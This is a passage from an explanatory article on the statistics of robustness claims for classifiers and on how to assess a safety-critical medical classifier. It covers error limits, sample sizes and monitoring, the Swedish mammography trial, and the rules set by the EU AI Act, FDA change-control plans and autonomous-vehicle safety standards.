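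A t-test can reach statistical significance with only five hospitals because it also uses the size of the gains. If the five gains were 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 points, the average would be 1.5 points and t would be about 4.2, with a p-value of 0.013. But the t-test assumes that gains at different hospitals roughly follow a bell curve, and five numbers are too few to check this.

Running three seeds at each hospital doesn't solve the problem, because the evidence still comes from only five hospitals. If all 15 differences favoured the new procedure, a sign test that treated them as independent would give a p-value of 0.00006, which would overstate the evidence.

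Both tests are also approximate, because the training sets overlap. With five hospitals, any two rounds share three of their four training hospitals, so an unusual hospital can affect several results. The test hospitals also need to vary in the same ways as the hospitals where the classifier will be used, so five Dutch hospitals are a poor sample if the developers plan to sell it in India.

### Testing several kinds of shift

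A gain at new hospitals doesn't establish a gain under noise or on patients without a chest drain, so a general claim of robustness needs several kinds of test. D'Amour and colleagues describe three. A stratified test compares groups within ordinary test data, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test uses data from a changed source, such as a new camera. A contrastive test changes one feature of an input and checks whether the answer changes when it shouldn't, for instance by removing the drain from an X-ray without altering the lung. A classifier could rely on the drain without any loss of average accuracy, and a contrastive test would reveal this directly.

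Running many tests makes it easier to find a gain by luck. If an optimizer has no effect and researchers run 15 independent tests, one for each kind of corruption, the probability of at least one significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. Researchers can avoid this by naming one main measure before they start, such as the average over all 15, and treating the separate results as exploratory.

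Counting wins across datasets requires similar care. Naganuma and colleagues report that non-adaptive optimizers won on 11 of 12 tasks at matched in-distribution accuracy, and on 10 of 12 when the best runs were compared. If the tasks were independent, a sign test would give p-values of 0.006 and 0.04. But two datasets are each counted twice among the 12 tasks, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than these p-values suggest.

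The test also loses its value if researchers design the training around it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out rotating the training images for Rotated MNIST because researchers already know that the test images are rotated. Using knowledge of how stains or scanners vary is reasonable at real hospitals, but the benefit then comes partly from that knowledge. A fair comparison of two optimizers therefore uses the same augmentation for both.

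Other parts of the system can also change the result. Abdelzad and colleagues compared two detectors of unfamiliar inputs on networks trained to recognise clothing. One detector uses the network's confidence, and the other measures how far the network's outputs are from those typical of each class. The distance-based detector was much better at recognising pure noise on a network trained with SGD, but the confidence-based detector was better on one trained with Adamax, a variant of Adam. A comparison with one detector, architecture or augmentation may therefore not hold with another.

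### Comparing models at the same in-distribution accuracy

To claim that an optimizer adds effective robustness, researchers must separate its effect on accuracy under distribution shift from its effect on accuracy in general. They can measure each model's distance from a trend line. They can also compare models with the same in-distribution accuracy, which doesn't require the trend to be linear.

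Naganuma and colleagues divided in-distribution accuracy into ten bands, each ten percentage points wide, and averaged the shifted accuracy of each optimizer's models within a band. Models in the same band can still differ widely in the shifted accuracy expected of them. On the invented trend line used earlier, a model with 93% in-distribution accuracy should have 84.8% shifted accuracy, and a model with 97% should have 91.8%, yet both fall in the top band. If one optimizer's models clustered near 93% and the other's near 97%, the second optimizer's average would be about 7 points higher even if the two had the same effective robustness.

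Narrower bands reduce this problem but contain fewer models. A team with few runs could instead fit a curve for each optimizer and compare the curves at the same in-distribution accuracy. This comparison is reliable only in the range of accuracies covered by models from both optimizers. If every model from the new optimizer is more accurate than every baseline model, the team has to extend the baseline's curve beyond its data, where the true relation may not follow the curve.

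Finished runs with different settings give a cleaner comparison of optimizers at matched accuracy than stopping the better optimizer early. Early stopping makes the runs differ in training length as well as optimizer, and Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness rises and falls during fine-tuning.

A hospital choosing a finished classifier should compare fully tuned models on data like its own, rather than models matched on accuracy.

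### Keeping test data out of training

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches training or tuning. It usually makes scores too high, and it can favour whichever procedure memorises more. The best-known example is putting films of the same patient in both the training and test sets. Dividing the data by patient prevents this.

Leakage between data sources is easy to miss. In the usual version of Rotated MNIST, every source contains the same 1,000 handwritten digits at a different angle, so every test digit also appears in training at other angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz avoided this by giving each source different digits. Public X-ray collections can also overlap, for example when one takes its films from another. Researchers therefore need to trace where the images came from rather than rely on dataset names.

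Ruan and colleagues' comparison has a milder form of leakage. They chose each optimizer's settings by accuracy on the ImageNet validation images, and ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of those images. The effect is probably small and similar for all three optimizers, because they tried the same number of settings for each. But a difference of 0.3 points is also small, and tuning on held-out training images would have removed the doubt.

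### Using the same test set again and again

A test set can also lose its value gradually, because repeatedly testing new variants and keeping the better one tends to favor choices that happen to suit those images. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good variants, and chance moves each score independently with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On average, the best of the 20 will score 0.37 points too high. If the standard deviation were 2.4 points, as it is between seeds on pixelated images, the best would score about 4.5 points too high.

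Public benchmarks make this problem worse because many teams test on the same images and publish mainly their successes. Recht and colleagues found that most ImageNet models kept their approximate rank on new photographs after years of benchmark reuse. This is stronger evidence for large differences between models than for small ones, and a new optimizer usually brings a small gain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest limiting access to the test data. When they chose settings with data from the test source, they allowed each method 20 queries, one per setting, and didn't use those data to decide when to stop training. They also mention adding random noise to each reported score, which lets more teams reuse a test set because each score reveals little about the images. For a medical classifier, the simplest protection is to fix every setting and then test the classifier once on films from hospitals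 whose data the developers have never used.

### The least evidence that each claim needs

The claims in the table become broader from top to bottom. The seed numbers are minimums for tests where results vary little between runs.

| Claim | Least design that supports it |
|---|---|
| This trained model is more accurate than that one on data like these. | Both models tested on the same images, which played no part in training or tuning, with a paired test of the difference |
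| This training procedure gives higher benchmark accuracy for this dataset and architecture. | Comparable tuning budgets with suitable ranges for each procedure, at least five seeds each, and a test of the difference between averages |
| It gives higher accuracy under this particular shift. | The same tuning and repetition, settings chosen without the shifted test data, and enough seeds for the variation under that shift |
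| It improves robustness to this shift by more than its benchmark gain predicts. | All of the above, plus a trend line or a comparison at closely matched in-distribution accuracy |
| It improves accuracy at new hospitals of this kind. | Fair tuning and several seeds at six or more hospitals, each left out of training and tuning in turn, with hospitals as the unit of analysis |
| It improves robustness in general. | Gains in effective robustness on several datasets, architectures and kinds of shift, including new sites and spurious correlations, with the main measure named in advance and the tuning search repeated |

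## How should a safety-critical classifier be assessed before and after release?

The makers should first list the errors that could hurt someone and set a limit on how often each may happen. They should then check that the classifier stays within those limits, first on stored data and later in real use, where staff react to its output and conditions change. Retraining with a new optimizer produces a new classifier, so the makers have to repeat most of these checks even if they changed nothing else.

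### Starting from the errors that cause harm

Suppose the chest X-ray classifier is meant to flag films that may show a pneumothorax, so that a radiologist reads them first. Its makers should state this intended use and the operating conditions, such as adult patients, frontal films and certain scanner models. They can then list the errors that matter under those conditions. The limits below are invented.

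| Error | Possible harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a pneumothorax in a patient without a chest drain | Treatment starts late | 2% of these patients |
| Missing a pneumothorax in a patient with a drain | Doctors learn late that the drain isn't working | 5% of these patients |
| Flagging a film without a pneumothorax | Other urgent films wait longer, and staff may start to ignore flags | 8% of these films |
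| Classifying an unsuitable film, such as a child's | Staff may trust an answer that nobody has tested | 5% of unsuitable films |

Overall accuracy isn't in the table, because it can rise even when the classifier exceeds one of these limits.

Each limit should depend on what happens after the error. For a missed pneumothorax, a rough calculation is

serious harm per film = prevalence × miss rate × chance that nobody catches the miss in time × chance that the delay causes serious harm

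With invented values of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, this gives 2 cases of serious harm per 100,000 films. If the hospital instead let the classifier clear films that no radiologist would read, the third value, the chance that a radiologist also misses the case, would rise to 100%, and the harm to 20 cases per 100,000. To keep the harm at 2 cases, the makers would have to cut the classifier's miss rate from 5% to 0.5%. The third value is easy to underestimate, because the cases a classifier misses are often faint ones that a radiologist may overlook too.

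In a non-binding discussion paper in August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, proposed a similar way to sort the risks of devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the two axes are how far a device acts by itself and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be.

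### Measures that match the limits

Unlike AUC, sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier raises an alarm. AUC can therefore improve after retraining while the classifier in use misses more patients. The invented example below assumes that scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The old network's scores average 0 for films without a pneumothorax and 3 for films with one. The retrained network's scores average −0.5 and 2.7.

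| Network | AUC | Threshold | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.983 | 1.5 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Retrained, old threshold | 0.988 | 1.5 | 88.5 | 97.7 |
| Retrained, new threshold | 0.988 | 1.2 | 93.3 | 95.5 |

The retrained network is better only after its developers reset the threshold. With the old threshold, the share of missed cases rises from 6.7% to 11.5%. The developers should choose the new threshold using validation data.

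A classifier's makers also need to know its sensitivity and specificity for each group of patients who might fare worse, such as those without a chest drain. If the groups are small, the worst group's result can look alarming by chance. Suppose a classifier's true sensitivity is 90% in each of ten groups, and the test includes 50 cases per group. The lowest of the ten measured sensitivities would average about 83%. The makers should therefore name the important groups in advance and collect enough cases from each.

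A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 20% of the films it rates at 20% show the condition. A common summary sorts the films into bands by predicted probability and computes

calibration error = Σ (films in band / all films) × |observed share − average predicted probability|

Suppose 900 films have an average prediction of 1%, but 2% of them show a pneumothorax. Another 100 films have an average prediction of 80%, but 60% show one. The calibration error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 percentage points. The low-risk films contribute only 0.9 points, although they include twice as many cases as predicted. If the hospital puts off reading low-risk films, the error for those films matters most, and the makers should report it separately.

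Some classifiers can also abstain and leave a film to a radiologist. Assessors can judge whether this helps by comparing it with abstaining at random. If a classifier misses 20 pneumothoraces in 10,000 films, abstaining on a random 500 films would prevent one miss on average. A useful abstention rule might select 500 films that include 12 of the 20. The abstention rate needs a limit, because a maker could reach almost any miss rate by having the classifier abstain often enough.

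### How many cases a low error rate needs

A test without a single miss doesn't establish that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the classifier catches all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a classifier misses none of n positive cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n, where 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the makers therefore need about 3,000 positive cases without a miss. If 2% of films show a pneumothorax, they would have to collect about 150,000 films to find that many. Each miss increases the number of positive cases they need.

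| Misses in the test | Positive cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Positive cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 770 | 7,800 |

The smallest test that a classifier could pass is usually too small in practice, because it allows no misses. If the limit is a miss rate of 0.1%, a classifier with a true rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a miss. Even one with a rate of 0.01% would fail about a quarter of the time. A maker who expects to be only slightly below the limit needs a much larger test that allows some misses.

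At such low rates, wrong labels matter too. If experts wrongly recorded a pneumothorax in 0.3% of 3,000 films, a perfect classifier would appear to miss nine cases. The films' independence also matters, because ten films of one patient's collapsed lung provide much less evidence than one film from each of ten patients.

Above all, the bound applies only to the population that the cases came from. Suppose patients without a drain make up 1% of the 3,000 positive cases, or 30 people. If the classifier misses none of those 30, the upper bound on its miss rate for that group is still 9.5%. A classifier with a true miss rate of 5% in that group and zero elsewhere would have a 21% chance of a perfect score on all 3,000 cases. At a hospital where 40% of pneumothorax patients have no drain, it would miss 2% of cases, 20 times the 0.1% limit it appeared to meet. Adding a few hundred films of patients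 without a drain would help a great deal, while adding more films from the original hospitals would help little.

### From stored data to real use

An internal test takes few resources and can rule out a bad classifier early. An external test on films from other hospitals comes next, because accuracy usually falls at new sites. Both tests use films that someone has already selected and cleaned.

In a silent trial, the classifier runs on every new film at a hospital, but staff don't see its output. This tests it on duplicate films, wrongly labelled views and the true mix of patients, without letting a failure affect anyone's care. Radiologists' reports can serve as labels, since the classifier didn't influence them. A retrained version can also run silently beside the version in use, so the makers can see which patients the change would affect.

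Silent trials are usually too small to establish a very low miss rate. A hospital that takes 50,000 suitable films a year, 2% of them with a pneumothorax, sees about 250 cases in three months. If the classifier missed none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 1.2%. Collecting 3,000 cases would take three years.

In a prospective study, staff then use the output and researchers measure what happens to patients. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI describes a similar range of evidence, from tests on past patient data through silent use to prospective or randomised studies. The National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes that the choice could depend on the device's risk. Matching the evidence to the risk is sensible for classifiers too. A tool that only reorders a queue may not need a randomised trial, but one that decides which patients a doctor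 will not examine probably does.

### Testing a classifier together with its users

The best recent example of such a study is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

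The main outcome was interval cancer, which Gommers and colleagues define as a primary breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This outcome suits a safety study because it counts the cancers that screening missed, whether through the classifier or the radiologists.

| Measure | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
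|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (%) | 80.5 | 73.8 |
| Specificity (%) | 98.5 | 98.5 |

HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives interval cancer rates that correspond to about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, but with so few cancers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, and found that it was. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes Gommers as saying the trial was not large enough to show superiority.

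The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031, according to epocrates), but it is weaker evidence of fewer missed cancers than it seems. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The percentages imply that screening found about 80 more cancers with AI than without (about 340 versus 260) but had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing and would not have caused symptoms for years. Finding them early could still help some women, but it raises sensitivity even if screening misses just as many dangerous cancers.

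The trial also measured radiologists' reading workload, which was 44% lower in the interim results, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. No test on stored images could establish this saving, because it depends on how radiologists behave when they know the AI's assessment. It also depends on the programme otherwise having two radiologists read every examination, so a country with a single reader per mammogram couldn't expect the same result.

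This trial took too long to repeat after every retraining. The first women joined in April 2021 and the full results appeared in January 2026, and a company could have retrained its classifier many times in that period.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can detect some changes within days and others only after months. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest films a week and the classifier normally flags about 90. Chance alone would rarely move that weekly count by more than 27. If a scanner update raises it to 150, staff can tell within the first week that something is wrong, without knowing any patient's true diagnosis.

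A rise in misses is much harder to detect. The same hospital has about 20 pneumothorax cases a week, so a miss rate of 5% means one miss a week. If that rate doubled, the hospital would need about three months of data to distinguish the change reliably from chance. It would need longer if nobody looked for misses systematically, or if they were discovered only when patients returned. Interval cancers, for example, can take two years to appear.

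The makers should track the inputs, the alarm rate and the abstention rate as early warnings, and confirmed errors as the measure of harm. They should also decide beforehand what result would make them withdraw the classifier or return to an earlier version. An earlier version is a sound fallback only if the hospital's scanners and patients haven't changed since the makers tested it.

### European law

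Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and makers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this. Where appropriate, makers must also guard against adversarial examples, which Article 15 treats as a cybersecurity issue.

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act doesn't say what level of accuracy or robustness is appropriate. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The article also requires makers to state a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its robustness. A maker who retrains with a new optimizer would have to update the stated accuracy, but the instructions might not show a loss of accuracy on shifted data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity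 in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. These dates won't move automatically if technical standards are late. Existing EU law on medical devices applies in the meantime.

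Retraining could bring an older classifier under the Act. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Suppose a company releases a chest X-ray classifier in 2027 and retrains it with Muon in 2029. The intended use and architecture are the same, but every weight is different. The company could argue that this isn't a significant design change, but that argument would be much weaker if the retrained classifier missed different patients. The company would have to test both versions to find out whether it does.

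### US rules for medical devices

In the United States, a maker must generally make a new submission to the FDA before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A new optimizer could easily have such an effect. But the maker can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan with the original device, and then make the planned changes without a new submission each time. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current version, from August 2025, covers the same parts. Neither version is binding.

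A plan can cover a new optimizer, since the FDA's 2024 text lists optimization methods among the parts of a device that retraining might change, along with loss functions, augmentation and architecture. The maker should explain the reason for each change and keep the test data away from the developers. If the maker intends to reuse the test data, it should explain in the plan how it will prevent developers from learning too much about the data. The FDA also asks which high-risk groups the maker will test, whether a gain in sensitivity could reduce specificity too much, and whether errors in the experts' labels tend to coincide with the device's errors. If the new version fails the agreed criteria because of the planned change, the maker must record the failure and not release that version.

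The FDA gives hypothetical examples of what a plan does and doesn't cover. The maker of a patient monitor could retrain it to reduce false alarms if sensitivity stayed within an agreed margin of the original device's. The maker of software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays could not use its plan to add pneumothorax detection, even if it trained the software on the same images. The maker of ventilator software would probably need a new submission if it departed from its plan only by using a different method to establish the correct answers.

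Whether a retrained classifier meets the agreed margin can depend on the number of test cases. Suppose the old classifier caught 950 of 1,000 pneumothoraces and the retrained one caught 945, with 25 caught only by the old one and 20 only by the new one. The difference is −0.5 points, with a standard error of √45 / 1,000, or 0.67 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss of sensitivity is 1.6 points, which is within a margin of 2. With 400 cases and the same percentages, the bound would be 2.2 points and the new version would fail. A maker with too few test cases may therefore be unable to release a version that is just as good as the old one.

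Small losses can also add up. Ten updates that each lowered sensitivity by half a percentage point would together lower it by 5 points, although each might pass a comparison with the version before it. The FDA therefore recommends comparing a new version with both the original device and the last modified one.

The FDA's broader guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), has recommendations for a device's whole life but was still a draft in July 2026. The FDA has put the final version on its B-list of lower-priority documents.

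### Vehicles and safety cases

Driverless vehicles show why testing alone can't establish safety. By the same 3/n rule, a vehicle would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it has fewer than one per 100 million miles. Retraining its pedestrian detector would restart the count. Makers therefore combine tests with a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

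A safety case links each measurement to a hazard. The makers of a car's pedestrian detector should count missed pedestrians instead of missed frames, because errors in successive video frames are not independent. Suppose the car can stop in time if the detector recognises a pedestrian in at least one of ten successive frames. If the detector missed 5% of frames independently, the chance of missing all ten would be about one in ten trillion, but it may miss a person in an unusual posture in every frame. A new optimizer could improve accuracy per frame by making the detector recognise ordinary pedestrians more consistently, while the detector still misses the same people in every frame.

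UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is a standard for such arguments and covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its scope, as GlobalSpec reproduces it, includes the effects of incomplete or biased training and test data. It also includes unstructured situations, such as several injured people calling for driverless taxis outside a building, unless the safety case expressly excludes them. The 2023 edition is the latest. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a meeting of the standard's technical committee in April 2026.

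ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles, with or without a driver. It describes properties of AI systems that a maker can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains, but it doesn't detail particular methods such as deep networks. A 2024 draft has sections on metrics and thresholds and on the choice of development measures. A new optimizer is a change of development measure, so the maker would have to justify it and check the thresholds again. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

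Neither document specifies exactly which evidence a new optimizer affects. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), is more useful for that. It divides the safety case for a machine-learning component into six stages: its role in the wider system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. After a change of optimizer, the first two stages can usually stay unchanged, because the hazards and their limits are the same. The data stage may also stay unchanged if the test cases are still unseen. The makers have to revise the training stage and repeat the verification, since every result there describes the old weights. They also have to check the deployed system again, because other parts of it may depend on the detector's scores.

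### Does revalidation discourage improvement?

Repeating these tests takes time, and the delay can harm patients. Suppose 100 hospitals use a classifier that misses 5% of pneumothoraces, and each hospital sees 1,000 cases a year. A retrained version that misses 4% would prevent 1,000 misses a year, so a six-month delay would result in about 500 additional misses. A maker who expects a long review may also decide not to retrain the classifier.

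Industry groups and some lawyers make related complaints. RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* reports that two associations of device makers want the draft guidance on AI-enabled devices to treat simple and complex systems differently. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. The burden they describe is real, although none of the three is specifically about retraining with a new optimizer.

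Approving planned changes in advance answers much of this objection. The regulator reviews the tests and limits once, and the maker can then release each version that passes. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has already authorised such plans in all three of its main review pathways. Advance approval also gives the maker a reason to state the limits before seeing the results, which makes a bad result harder to excuse later.

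But a plan removes only the wait for a new review. The maker still needs the cases, which are often the most expensive part. The FDA also recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes. A plan that names Adam and SGD might not cover an optimizer invented two years later, and a plan for "any optimizer" might be too vague for approval. Makers could reasonably ask for the broader plan if the tests were strict enough, because the harm to a patient depends on the classifier's errors, not on which optimizer trained it.

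The more differently a new version behaves, the less the earlier evidence applies to it. Suppose the makers of the Swedish mammography system retrained it and ran both versions on 100,000 stored examinations. If the versions disagreed on only 1,000 about whether one or two radiologists should read the images, the makers could examine those 1,000 closely. The trial would remain good evidence for the new version if few of those examinations came from women who later had cancer. If the new version had assigned one reader instead of two to many of those women, the makers would need a new prospective study, even if benchmark accuracy had risen.
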